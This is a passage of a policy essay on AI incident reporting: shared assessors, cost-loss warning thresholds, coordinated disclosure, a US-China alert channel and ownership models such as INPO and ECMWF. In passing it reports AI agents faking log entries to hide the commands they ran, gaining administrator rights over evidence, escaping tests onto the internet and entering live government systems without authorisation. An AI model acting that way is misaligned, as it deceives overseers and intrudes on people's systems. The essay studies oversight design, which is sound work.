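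### One record, several assessors

Weather centres already feed shared observations into different models, and AI assessors could likewise work from a shared incident record. One body could keep the record and assess every entry, while a second examined the most serious cases and a random sample of the rest. The second should reach its own view before reading the first body's assessment, because otherwise it may defer to it.

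Assessors who share a record also share its gaps. When airlines grounded most of their flights in the spring of 2020, forecasters everywhere lost the readings those aircraft normally send. The European centre had found in an earlier experiment that removing all aircraft data made its short-range forecasts of wind and temperature at cruising height up to 15% worse. Comparing more models couldn't have replaced the missing readings.

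With AI, gaps in the record may be deliberate. A developer can leave out an incident or describe it vaguely, which will mislead every assessor. The agents may also tamper with the evidence. METR estimated that about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed contained faked entries, in which the log showed a different command from the one the agent had run. The fakes were small experiments and easy to spot. But by 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents had administrator rights on the system that held the messages, and OpenAI didn't copy the messages until the next day. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents had altered them, but can't rule it out.

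The remedy is a second source of evidence. Hugging Face had its own logs of the attack, which OpenAI's agents would have had to alter separately. A cloud provider's traffic records could serve the same purpose, and so could copies of a developer's logs that its agents cannot change. Assessors should also be able to draw their own random sample of the original transcripts and analyse it with a model from a different developer.

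In the earlier example, adding a third assessor who works from the same record lowers the chance that everyone misses a real danger from 11% to 10.1%. With only two assessors, a second source of evidence would lower that chance to about 7% if it cut the share of misses with a common cause from a half to a quarter. Once there are two competent assessors, extra money should usually go to better evidence.

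## Warning: who should be told, and by whom

A correct assessment can prevent harm only if someone who can act on it hears and believes it. Disaster agencies usually want a single authority to issue the warning. In March 2005, three months after the Indian Ocean tsunami, Sri Lankan legislators called for one national body to issue warnings, and LIRNEasia welcomed a news report of this headed "One Voice". A single authority suits floods better than AI incidents, because the people who need an AI warning differ widely in what they can do about it, and some of the details are dangerous to publish.

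### One message, several speakers

People who hear conflicting warnings tend to wait. Mileti and Sorensen (1990) reviewed the research on disaster warnings in *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* and concluded that people are more likely to believe and follow a warning when the messages agree. If the radio tells a household to leave and a police officer tells it to stay, the road may flood while the household works out who is right.

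A single source of warnings can be wrong, though. On 11 September 2001, after a plane hit the north tower of the World Trade Center, an announcement in the south tower told people that their building was safe and they could go back to their offices. A couple of minutes later, a second announcement told them they could leave if conditions warranted it. The second plane hit the south tower about a minute after that. Many who had ignored the first announcement and kept walking down survived.

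Most people don't act on a single warning. They first look out of the window, phone a relative or try another channel. Researchers call this milling, and Mileti and Sorensen treat it as a normal part of responding to a warning. Milling can also expose a false alarm. On 13 January 2018 Hawaii's emergency agency sent phones an alert about an incoming missile at 8.07 a.m. and didn't send them a correction until 8.45. One of Hawaii's members of Congress had posted at 8.19 that the alert was false, so anyone who checked elsewhere could have found out 26 minutes earlier.

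The evidence therefore supports having several sources repeat one agreed message, rather than relying on a single speaker. A shared body could write the notice about an AI fault, and the developer, the software's maintainers and the national cybersecurity agency could each confirm it. Engineers will want to check a notice before they shut anything down, so it should include a contact they can call.

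### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

Simmons and Sutter (2009) studied American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*. Tornadoes killed more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths.

False alarms have less effect on hurricane evacuations. For *Crying Wolf* (1998), Dow and Cutter surveyed South Carolina residents after two hurricanes in 1996 threatened the state but came ashore farther north. The false alarms had little influence on whether residents chose to leave. One possible reason for the difference is that people have days to follow a hurricane's path for themselves but only minutes to follow a tornado's.

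*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested in the laboratory how false alarms affect decisions. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer that raised false alarms at different rates. Very high and very low rates both led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Adding the probability of a freeze to the forecast improved participants' decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

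False alarms about AI incidents are probably easier to manage than false alarms about tornadoes. A shared body would warn perhaps a few hundred organisations and could explain to each why an alarm had been wrong. Mileti and Sorensen concluded that false alarms do little harm when people learn the reasons for them. But security teams that already receive too many alerts may not read the explanation.

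### When a warning is worth acting on

The car owner in the hail example paid for shelter only if the expected damage was greater than the cost. Forecasters call this the cost-loss rule. Suppose that protection costs C and would prevent a loss of L, and that the probability of harm is p. Someone who acts pays C for certain, while someone who doesn't loses pL on average. Acting is therefore worthwhile when

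p > C / L

As an invented example, if a developer can avert a $50 million loss by pausing its agents for a day at a cost of $2 million, it should pause whenever the chance of that loss is above 2/50, or 4%. Other recipients of the same warning will have different thresholds because their costs and potential losses differ.

| Recipient | Protective step | Cost | Loss prevented | Worth doing above |
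|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software maintainer | Replace a set of passwords | $1,000 | $1 million | 0.1% |
| Developer | Pause its agents for a day | $2 million | $50 million | 4% |
| Hospital | Disconnect an AI system that schedules operations | $300,000 | $1 million | 30% |

A single yes-or-no alarm set at 4% would suit only the developer. If the chance of harm were 2%, the alarm would not sound, and the maintainer would miss the opportunity to spend $1,000 to avoid an expected loss of $20,000. At 10% the alarm would sound, and a hospital that obeyed it would spend $300,000 to avoid an expected loss of $100,000. If the notice gave the probability instead, all three could decide correctly.

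Assessors can't be that precise about a fault nobody has seen before, but even a rough estimate helps. In the earlier example of two assessors and 1,000 reports, a case has about a 2% chance of being a real danger when only one assessor raises the alarm, and about 74% when both do. A 2% chance is enough to justify replacing passwords but not pausing agents, while a 74% chance justifies every step in the table. Disaster agencies already have an international standard for sharing this kind of information, the Common Alerting Protocol, which has separate fields for the severity, urgency and certainty of a threat.

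The rule also makes a high rate of false alarms weaker evidence of incompetence. A developer could be right to pause whenever the risk reaches 4% and still pause unnecessarily 24 times for each time it prevents harm.

A harder problem is that the developer may not bear the whole loss. If only $10 million of the $50 million would fall on the developer and the rest on other people, its own threshold is 2/10, or 20%. A warning of a 10% risk would give it no financial reason to pause, even though pausing would be best for everyone overall. Fixing this takes liability, regulation or an advance agreement on what a developer will do at each level of risk, rather than better warnings.

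### What makes an AI warning different

The people who need an AI warning first are mostly engineers. They work for other developers whose agents may have the same fault, maintain software that an agent has exploited, or run power grids, hospitals and other systems that an agent might reach. The public can often do little, although a family would want to know about a chatbot that encourages self-harm. The organisation whose systems an agent has already entered also needs to know. The developer should tell it directly, as the long waits at Services Australia and the Philadelphia police show.

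The details that help a maintainer close a security gap can also help an attacker exploit it, whereas publishing the height of a river doesn't make the flood worse. Suppose that each organisation on a confidential mailing list has a 1% chance of leaking a notice before there is a fix. The chance of a leak is then about 5% with five recipients, 39% with 50 and 99% with 500. A sensitive warning is therefore not quite non-rival. Sending another copy costs nothing, but each new recipient makes the warning a little less safe for everyone who already has it.

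Warnings can also be worth money to people who have no interest in safety. In 2016 the security firm MedSec found flaws in St Jude Medical's heart devices and took them to an investment firm, Muddy Waters, which bet that St Jude's share price would fall and then published the flaws in August. The shares lost about 5% that day. The US Food and Drug Administration confirmed in January 2017 that the devices had security flaws, and St Jude released a fix. By then, attackers had been able to read about the flaws for more than four months while patients had no protection.

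If a shared body warned developers about one another's faults, people who saw the warnings would face similar temptations. A sales team could show a customer the notice about a rival's agents, and an investor could trade on it. Sending the notice to every member at the same time, and banning members from trading on it or using it in sales, would reduce the advantage of having it. Leaving out the developer's name wherever engineers can fix the fault without it would also help, though members may guess the name because there are so few leading developers.

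Restricting the warning to members makes it a club good. The European flood system also restricts its warnings, but its members are mostly public authorities whose job is to warn the people at risk. A group of AI developers would have no such duty. Its members would repair their own systems, but a small developer, school or hospital outside the group that uses the same kind of agent might not be warned.

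### Releasing a warning in steps

Computer security has long used a compromise between secrecy and publication called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, the two agree on a publication date, and the maker works on a fix in the meantime. An AI warning could follow the same pattern, with more people learning about the fault at each step.

| Step | Who is told | What they receive |
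|---|---|---|
| Private notice | The developer concerned and any known victims | Everything needed to stop the incident |
| Restricted circulation | Other developers, maintainers and operators who may be exposed | Enough to find the fault and fix it |
| Publication | Everyone | What happened, who was affected and what to do |

The makers need a deadline, because otherwise they can keep a flaw secret indefinitely. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled software flaws since 1988, normally publishes after 45 days whether or not there is a fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, gives those companies 90 days. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora and colleagues, 2010) found that publishing a flaw made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any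 given moment.

It is hard to keep a warning secret for long, and doing so is unfair to those who aren't told. In June 2017 Google researchers told Intel and other chipmakers about Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in most modern processors that could let one program read another's data. Large technology firms worked on fixes in secret for about seven months. Outsiders noticed unusual changes to the Linux operating system and worked out that something was wrong, so the companies published on 3 January 2018, six days earlier than planned. Some smaller cloud firms hadn't been told and were unprepared. Intel hadn't told the US government either, although *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it had told some Chinese companies.

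A shared body could reduce the unfairness by issuing its advice separately from the technical explanation. A hospital can disconnect a scheduling agent without knowing how the agent escaped, so a public notice could advise disconnecting it on the first day. The notice may still give attackers a hint about where to look, as the changes to Linux did. But when an agent is already causing harm, somebody evidently knows how to trigger the fault or has let it happen by accident, so withholding the notice offers less protection.

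Delaying a warning until a fix is ready makes no sense when the fix can't reach everyone. A developer can update a model it runs on its own computers but can't recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. In that case, the warning has to go to the organisations an agent might attack, with advice on how to block it, and there are too many of them to warn through a secret list. There is usually little reason to restrict the details of faults that aren't about security, such as an agent mistaking a live website for a test.

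### A centre for routing AI flaws

Coordinated disclosure works best when one company makes the faulty product, but AI flaws often affect products from several companies. Longpre and Appel found that outside researchers who discover a flaw often report it to a single developer, or to nobody, because they don't know what to report or to whom, and may fear legal action. They also note that companies build models into products without telling the public, so a researcher can't easily identify everyone whose product might have the same flaw.

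Longpre and Appel propose a central office, a Disclosure Coordination Center, that would send each report to everyone in the supply chain who might need to act, including developers, data suppliers and the hubs that host models. They also want each developer to accept anonymous reports and to have a proper system for discussing a flaw with the person who found it. They note that many companies offer only an email address. Many bounty schemes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, cover only security, and they would extend these schemes to other kinds of safety fault.

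In a hypothetical case where 50 research groups each have to deal with 20 companies, they need 1,000 separate contacts. With one centre, they need 70. With two centres, where each group uses one and every company connects to both, they need 90. One centre requires the fewest contacts, so routing fits the definition of a natural monopoly, but almost all of the reduction comes from having a centre at all. Two centres could work well if they exchanged reports and agreed on their advice, since conflicting messages make people wait.

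The centre's hardest decision would be when to publish. Suppose a flaw affects five developers. Four can fix it in 30 days, but the fifth needs 120. Publishing on day 30 exposes the fifth developer's customers. Waiting until day 120 keeps everyone else uninformed for another 90 days and gives the other four developers no reward for being quick. As with Hirshleifer's sea wall, the slowest member determines how long everyone is at risk. A fixed deadline, extended only if the slow developer switches off the affected feature, would make that developer bear the burden of its delay.

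A centre would also need a record of who uses which model. Without one, it would have to send each report widely, which would make a leak likely. Developers know who their business customers are, so the centre could ask them to forward some notices, and they would not have to hand over their customer lists.

### The alert channel between the United States and China

An AI agent can attack a computer in another country as easily as one nearby, and the victim may mistake the attack for a hostile act by a foreign government. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 September 2026 that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" to China for AI incidents that could affect national security. He presented it as a way to communicate, not a treaty. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*,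 the United States kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although China has long wanted to reopen that issue.

China gave no public answer at first. Six days later, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold talks about AI in November. Wu (2026) notes in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the Chinese statement gave few details. The official texts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) don't define an incident, and they are almost identical except that the American one refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese one to "AI incidents".

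On 10 November Bessent said the US and China had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents, and that the new dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted that public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. When Xi and President Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks and Trump called for more cooperation on super intelligence. People's Daily's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention the channel.

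Having a channel doesn't ensure that anyone will use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two countries should get used to talking before an emergency comes. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Dialogue*, written before the September proposal, says that both countries also need agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds. Without them, it warns, support from the two leaders will produce “a channel rather than a process”.

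Each government's incentive to send an alert depends on what the other can see. If an American agent broke into a Chinese power company, the company might well notice, and Washington would gain by quickly explaining that nobody had ordered the attack. If the agent had only copied some files unnoticed, Washington could avoid embarrassment by saying nothing. The channel is therefore better suited to preventing retaliation than to spreading lessons. Even a truthful explanation may not convince the other side, because a government that had ordered an attack could also blame a runaway agent. Logs would help if the developer and the government were willing to share them.

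The Soviet Union did not publicly acknowledge the Chernobyl explosion of 26 April 1986 until two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. That September, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to notify others of nuclear accidents that could spread significant radiation across borders. Other countries can detect fallout even if the government responsible stays silent, but an AI fault may leave no trace abroad until another agent fails in the same way.

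Sending reports of technical flaws across this border would be harder still. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report security flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours. *Sleight of Hand*, an Atlantic Council report (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), found that the ministry shares these reports with organisations including the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency. A notice to a Chinese developer could therefore reach people who would rather use the flaw than fix it. American intelligence agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own use. But withholding the notice would leave the Chinese developer's agents, and anyone they reached, exposed. A reasonable compromise is to send protective advice across the border immediately and the full technical details once a fix is ready.

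### Thresholds for an international alert

The International Health Regulations show what a workable threshold could look like. They require a country assessing an outbreak to ask whether its impact is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread internationally, and whether it might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If any two answers are yes, the country has to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours. Officials can answer these questions before they know how many people will fall ill.

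Gomez and colleagues tested eight criteria on ten incidents, and these criteria are based on some of the same reasoning. A few kinds of event, such as the theft of a model's parameters, call for a response before anyone has confirmed harm. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado explain that once the damage is confirmed, it may be too late to contain it.

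Near misses that expose a shared weakness lead only to an alert. This fits the cost-loss rule because checking for a known weakness takes little effort, so it is worth doing even when harm is unlikely. When a legal test is too vague to apply quickly, Gomez and Machado recommend choosing measurable substitutes in advance and trying them out on real incidents.

These thresholds are broader than the American proposal to China, which covered only incidents serious enough to affect national security. If the Medicare statistics portal that OpenAI's agent entered had been Chinese, American officials might have seen a minor fault in a research task, while Chinese officials might have seen an intrusion into a state system. The country responsible for sending the alert decides whether the threshold has been met, even though the other country has more to lose if it isn't told. The two governments could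 reduce that problem by agreeing on a list of events that always require a call, beginning with any unauthorised entry by an AI agent into the other government's computers.

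## Ownership, funding and control of the shared body

The body that keeps the incident record, assesses the entries and sends out notices needs an owner. There are five main options, each with a working example in another field.

| Form | Example | Best argument for it | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | NASA's aviation reporting system | Only a state can compel reports and protect the people who make them | A government can cut its budget or interfere with its findings |
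| Industry consortium | The US nuclear operators' institute | Engineers will tell colleagues what they would keep from a regulator | Members go easy on one another |
| Private operator under public contract | The CVE list of software flaws | The government can define the service and replace a poor supplier | The operator saves money where the government can't see |
| Intergovernmental body | The European weather centre | No single country controls it | Governments must agree before it can act |
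| Federation of separate bodies | Industry security exchanges | Each developer can report to a body it trusts | Information gets stuck between the bodies |

### A government agency

A statute can require developers to report incidents and prevent others from using those reports against them. Two bills in Congress use this power very differently.

H.R. 9333, which Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced, relies on volunteers. According to *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, from Ross's office, the bill would have NIST do for AI what its National Vulnerability Database does for software. A June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), has a usefully broad definition of a flaw. It covers conditions or behaviour that allow a breach of a safety or security policy, even if nobody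 intended or suffered harm, so it would include an agent's escape from a test.

NIST could keep the database or hand it to a university, a research institution or a group of them. For incidents, as opposed to flaws, NIST would only bring people together to consider a reporting process and judge whether it was worth the cost. NIST would have three years to report to Congress. The draft provides no money and gives reporters neither confidentiality nor immunity, so developers would have the same reasons to withhold information as they have now.

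The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a U.S. House bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, would require certain developers to report dangerous incidents to the Secretary of Commerce. PYMNTS reports that developers would have seven days after discovering an incident to report it, and that the Commerce Department would have to tell Congress about the most serious ones within 48 hours. Reportable incidents include a model's attempts to evade human oversight.

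Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported in July that the White House had set up a coordination group for AI developers and providers of essential services. The group shares information about weaknesses that AI systems find in other software. If a model finds a weakness in a hospital's software, for example, the group could tell the hospital. An incident in which an AI agent files visa applications on a live government site falls outside that purpose. Officials did not say which developers had joined.

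An agency depends on the government of the day, which can cut its funding, as happened at the weather service, or put pressure on it over its findings, as happened to FEWS NET over its Gaza warning. Fixed terms for the agency's leaders and a legal right to publish would help protect its findings, but they would not make foreign developers more willing to report their failures. Those developers have little reason to report to an American agency and may face political trouble at home if they do.

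### Why nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards as well as meet the regulator's. By December the companies that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They acted largely out of fear that a second accident anywhere could turn the public against every reactor in the country. The NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, says the companies recognised that the actions of any one of them affected all the others.

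Around 2010, INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and a third were engineers from other companies who came for that visit only. The team spent two weeks on site, and INPO then graded the plant from 1 to 5. Once a year INPO's president met privately with the 26 chief executives and revealed every plant's grade, and any executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot.

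INPO also had to show that it would act against a member. From 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania where some employees slept on the job. The regulator eventually shut the plant. An industry panel that INPO had convened condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

INPO has no legal power, so it relies on two other bodies to back it up. The regulator can close a plant. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that the companies own, sees INPO's assessments and charges well-run plants less. NEIL also requires its customers to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that a conventional insurer already covered the operators' liability before the Three Mile Island accident, and takes this as a sign that mutual insurers do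 the job better. It also cites research suggesting that self-policing lasts only while stricter regulation remains a threat.

American nuclear plants have far fewer automatic shutdowns than in the 1980s, and their workers receive much less radiation. The regulator tightened its rules over the same period, so INPO is not responsible for all of the improvement. Neither INPO nor the regulator caught the corrosion at Davis-Besse in Ohio before 2002, when workers discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold in the pressure.

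Most electricity companies in 1979 had a local monopoly, so nuclear operators could show one another their problems without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers. Suppose one developer's accident drives away $10 billion of its business and a rival picks up $2 billion of that. If new rules and public distrust cost the rival $500 million, it still gains $1.5 billion, but if they cost it $8 billion, it loses $6 billion. Developers therefore have good reason to prevent one another's catastrophes, but they may profit from one another's smaller incidents, which are the ones an early warning system most needs to collect.

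### What INPO keeps from the public, and who stays out

INPO's confidential reports encourage candour, but they have also replaced some public warnings. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) found that the regulator decided about 12 times in two years not to publish a notice because INPO had already told the industry privately. The regulator was publishing about 90 notices a year, so the public missed roughly one in sixteen. One unpublished notice concerned badly set relief valves at three plants. GAO recommended that the regulator publish such notices whatever INPO had done. If AI warnings were shared only within the industry, those left uninformed would include hospitals and schools that use a faulty agent.

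The regulator's inspectors had to read INPO's reports on each plant but were not allowed to take them away. This kept the regulator informed while leaving few copies in government files for outsiders to request. The arrangement is worth copying. An AI regulator could read a consortium's reports on the same terms, as long as it remained free to investigate for itself and publish what it found.

INPO is now having trouble recruiting newcomers. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot scheme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one start-up said it was too early to commit fully to a system designed around much larger plants. The regulator plans to reduce its own inspections, partly because it considers the industry's safety culture strong, but that reasoning won't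 apply to the start-ups if they stay out of INPO.

Compulsory insurance could close the gap. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests requiring AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual company. Developers would then have to accept the insurer's inspections. They would also pay for one another's accidents, which would give them a financial reason to care about a rival's safety, at least for accidents large enough to trigger a claim. But the insurer would have to price disasters that have never happened, and current AI policies cover only small and medium accidents.

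### Two industry exchanges for AI

The Frontier Model Forum is the nearest thing that AI developers have to INPO. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and they pay for it. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information:

- weaknesses that someone could exploit, such as ways round a model's safeguards
- threats to break into models or manipulate them
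- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons

Members may use what they receive only for safety and security. The forum also designed the system to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law. In an issue brief published two days before a NIST workshop in May 2026, the forum said the first year of sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it gave no figures. It hopes to admit more developers and is exploring ways to share with governments. In its slides for the workshop, the forum said it has no part in mandatory incident reporting.

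The breakouts at Irregular were a good test of the forum because all four developers involved were members. Yet Google learned about its own case from Irregular, and the four announcements were spread over seven weeks. The companies may have told one another more in private, but an agreement about attackers and dangerous capabilities doesn't obviously cover an agent that reaches the internet because a contractor set up a test badly.

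The Open Secure AI Alliance has a much wider membership. It had more than 120 members by August 2026, according to Muncaster's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (2026). Nvidia launched the alliance in July 2026, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, took over its governance in September, according to THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026).

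Its draft Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses, look for controls that keep failing, and publish tests and guidance. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's aviation scheme as a model and promises learning rather than blame. Membership would be open to developers, their business customers, cloud providers, researchers, infrastructure operators and governments. Cybersecurity Dive gives the proposed deadlines:

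| Deadline | What a member must do |
|---|---|
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of data |
| Four business days | Report an incident to the exchange |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary report, subject to legal, security and investigative limits |

These deadlines would require much faster reporting than occurred in the Medicare case. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August 2026, so the exchange would have heard about it by 18 August, 23 days before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. But the deadlines would bind only members, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance when it published the draft. Those two companies' agents caused four of the five incidents described earlier.

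The draft would prevent any single vendor from controlling the findings, but that may not be enough, because several vendors can share the same interest. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write the draft, and most of them sell security products or equipment that the exchange's guidance might favour.

Open membership doesn't protect against this. In 1980 American makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, feared that a fire safety association would approve plastic conduit. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, and the plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the leading steel manufacturer was not immune from antitrust law for this. SAFE could guard against such recruitment by giving each class of member a fixed share of the votes, however many people joined.

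### What a contract can't specify

A government could instead pay a private operator to run the shared body. Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, explain when this is risky. In their model, a manager can work on cutting costs or on improving quality, in ways that no contract could specify beforehand.

Suppose that effort e on cutting costs saves c(e) but reduces the value of the service to the public by b(e). A contractor on a fixed fee keeps the whole saving, so it goes on cutting until

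c′(e) = 1

that is, until another dollar of effort saves only a dollar. The public would be better off if it stopped earlier, where

c′(e) − b′(e) = 1

because the second equation counts the lost quality. A public employee needs permission to make the cut and keeps little of the saving, so has less reason to try. The same employee also has less reason to think of improvements. A contractor can negotiate a higher fee for a better service, while the government can take an employee's idea and give the employee little in return.

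In an invented example, an assessor could save $2 million a year by replacing experienced analysts with trainees. The trainees would miss more dangers, at an expected cost to everyone else of $6 million. A contractor would gain $2 million from the change, while society as a whole would lose a net $4 million. Suppose also that better software for matching reports would be worth $3 million and take $1 million of effort to develop. A contractor that could negotiate for half the value, or $1.5 million, would develop it, but a public manager who could expect only a quarter, or $750,000, would not.

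Hart, Shleifer and Vishny apply this to prisons. A contract can specify the size of the cells, but it is much harder to specify how guards should use force. A contractor that saves money by hiring cheaper, less experienced guards may therefore get a more violent prison without breaking the contract. They find a much stronger case for contracting out rubbish collection, where bad service is easy to see.

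Most missed incidents are hard to penalise through a contract. When an assessor overlooks a fault, nothing happens at first, so the government can't tell whether a year with few reported incidents was safe or the assessor was careless. It could measure part of the problem by planting test reports. If it added 100 invented reports of dangerous faults to the year's intake and the assessor missed 20, the true miss rate for such cases would probably be between 12% and 28%, and the contract could penalise anything higher. But whoever writes the tests has to know what a dangerous fault looks like, so the tests can't measure whether the assessor would notice a new kind.

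The theory therefore favours contracts for hosting the record and public employees for assessing it, the same division that bidding for a monopoly suggested.

The theory also assumes that the government wants good work. Officials who have promised that AI is safe may prefer to see few incidents reported, in which case a contractor with a long contract might be more independent than an agency. A non-profit contractor is a reasonable compromise because it has no owners to take the savings as profit, though it may still spend them on higher salaries. Battelle, a non-profit, ran the day-to-day work of NASA's aviation reporting system for many years.

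### A centre owned by several countries

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has belonged to its member states since 1975. The case for shared ownership was the natural monopoly argument applied to governments. According to its convention, reprinted in *Amendments to the Convention establishing the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts* (2006), improving the forecasts needed resources far beyond what one country could normally provide.

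ECMWF's 23 member states and 12 co-operating states provide most of its budget, in proportion to their gross national income (ECMWF, *Member States*). Each member state sends two representatives to the governing council, one of whom must come from its national weather service (ECMWF). The *Amended Convention* (2005) requires the council to meet at least once a year, with a majority of the voting members present.

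Some important ECMWF decisions need the agreement of two-thirds of the members, who must together pay at least two-thirds of the contributions (ECMWF set out this rule when it amended the convention). With 23 members, 16 must agree, so eight small countries can block a proposal. A few large countries can also block one if they together pay more than a third of the budget.

The same rule would work less well for AI. If the United States formed a similar body with the European Union's members, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia, it would have a little under half of the group's total income, so it would pay nearly half of the budget and could block any of these decisions by itself. The members could prevent that by capping each country's share of the budget at, say, 30%, but the other countries would then have to pay more.

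ECMWF's legal status would be very valuable to an AI incident body. ECMWF pays no direct taxes to its members and is immune from their courts, so that no state can profit from it or impose its own laws on the other members. An AI incident body with the same immunity could refuse to give a developer's report to an American plaintiff, who could still demand the underlying records from the developer. A good safe harbour would do roughly the same, protecting the report but not the records.

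The centre's members also had observations to share from the start, because national weather services make or collect them and lose nothing by passing them on. AI companies hold the incident records, so an intergovernmental body would receive only what each government had obtained from its own developers. Such a body would also take a long time to build. European governments took up the idea of a joint weather centre in 1967, and the centre issued its first operational forecasts in 1979.

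Several researchers have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) answers some common objections. Critics say governments don't agree about the danger of AI the way they agreed about nuclear weapons in 1957. The paper replies that the leading states already accept that advanced AI could threaten national security, though it concedes that scientists disagree about future systems. Critics also say inspectors can't count software as they count uranium. The paper replies that developing advanced AI takes physical resources, including a great deal of expensive equipment and electricity.

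That second reply works for checking who is training a large model, but it doesn't help much with incidents, because a data centre looks the same from outside whether or not an agent inside it has escaped. The IAEA, which critics also call a failure, has a mixed record. It missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991, but in 1992 it found a discrepancy in North Korea's account of its plutonium by analysing samples itself. That is a reason to let an AI inspector draw its own sample of logs.

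### A federation of separate bodies

Computer security already has a federation of information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs. In May 1998 President Clinton asked industries that run critical services to set them up. Banks opened theirs the next year, and electricity companies, hospitals and local governments now have their own. A member that notices an attack tells its centre, which can remove the member's name and pass the warning on. A colour code shows how widely recipients may share the warning, from red (named individuals only) to clear (everyone).

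The centres work because each one's members face similar attackers and can learn to trust its staff. They also suffer from the free-riding that Gordon and colleagues predicted. The US government's separate automated exchange of threat data had the same problem. Nextgov reported in 2018 that about 190 organisations outside the federal government had signed up, but only six were contributing. Organisations can receive data with little effort, but they need staff time and a lawyer's approval to contribute it.

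Separate centres can also miss a pattern that crosses sectors. If an AI agent causes trouble at a bank, a hospital and a power company, each centre may see only one odd event. The federation therefore still needs a common format and a shared place where somebody compares the cases.

CSET's proposal does this through a single rule-setting authority, which makes it more centralised than the word "federated" suggests. The law would require certain organisations to report specified incidents. Other groups could report voluntarily, and the public and journalists could submit what they had seen through a third route. An independent agency would investigate the most significant cases.

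The system would accept reports from several sources, which would make it harder for one developer to suppress an incident. Hugging Face could have reported the attack on it without waiting for OpenAI, and any member of the public could report a chatbot's dangerous advice. The proposal covers only the United States, so other countries would need similar bodies for their own developers.

Nuclear operators have shown how such bodies could connect. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in Moscow in 1989. It has regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, and INPO works with it to exchange operating data. Its members are the organisations that run the plants, so they could discuss equipment and training without waiting for their governments to resolve their disputes. AI developers in China and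 the United States might likewise report to separate centres that exchanged summaries. Both governments would worry about what the summaries revealed, because intelligence agencies could make more use of a flaw in an AI model than of a fault in a reactor valve.

### The current efforts compared

| Effort | Who belongs | Who pays | Who sees the data | What compels reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
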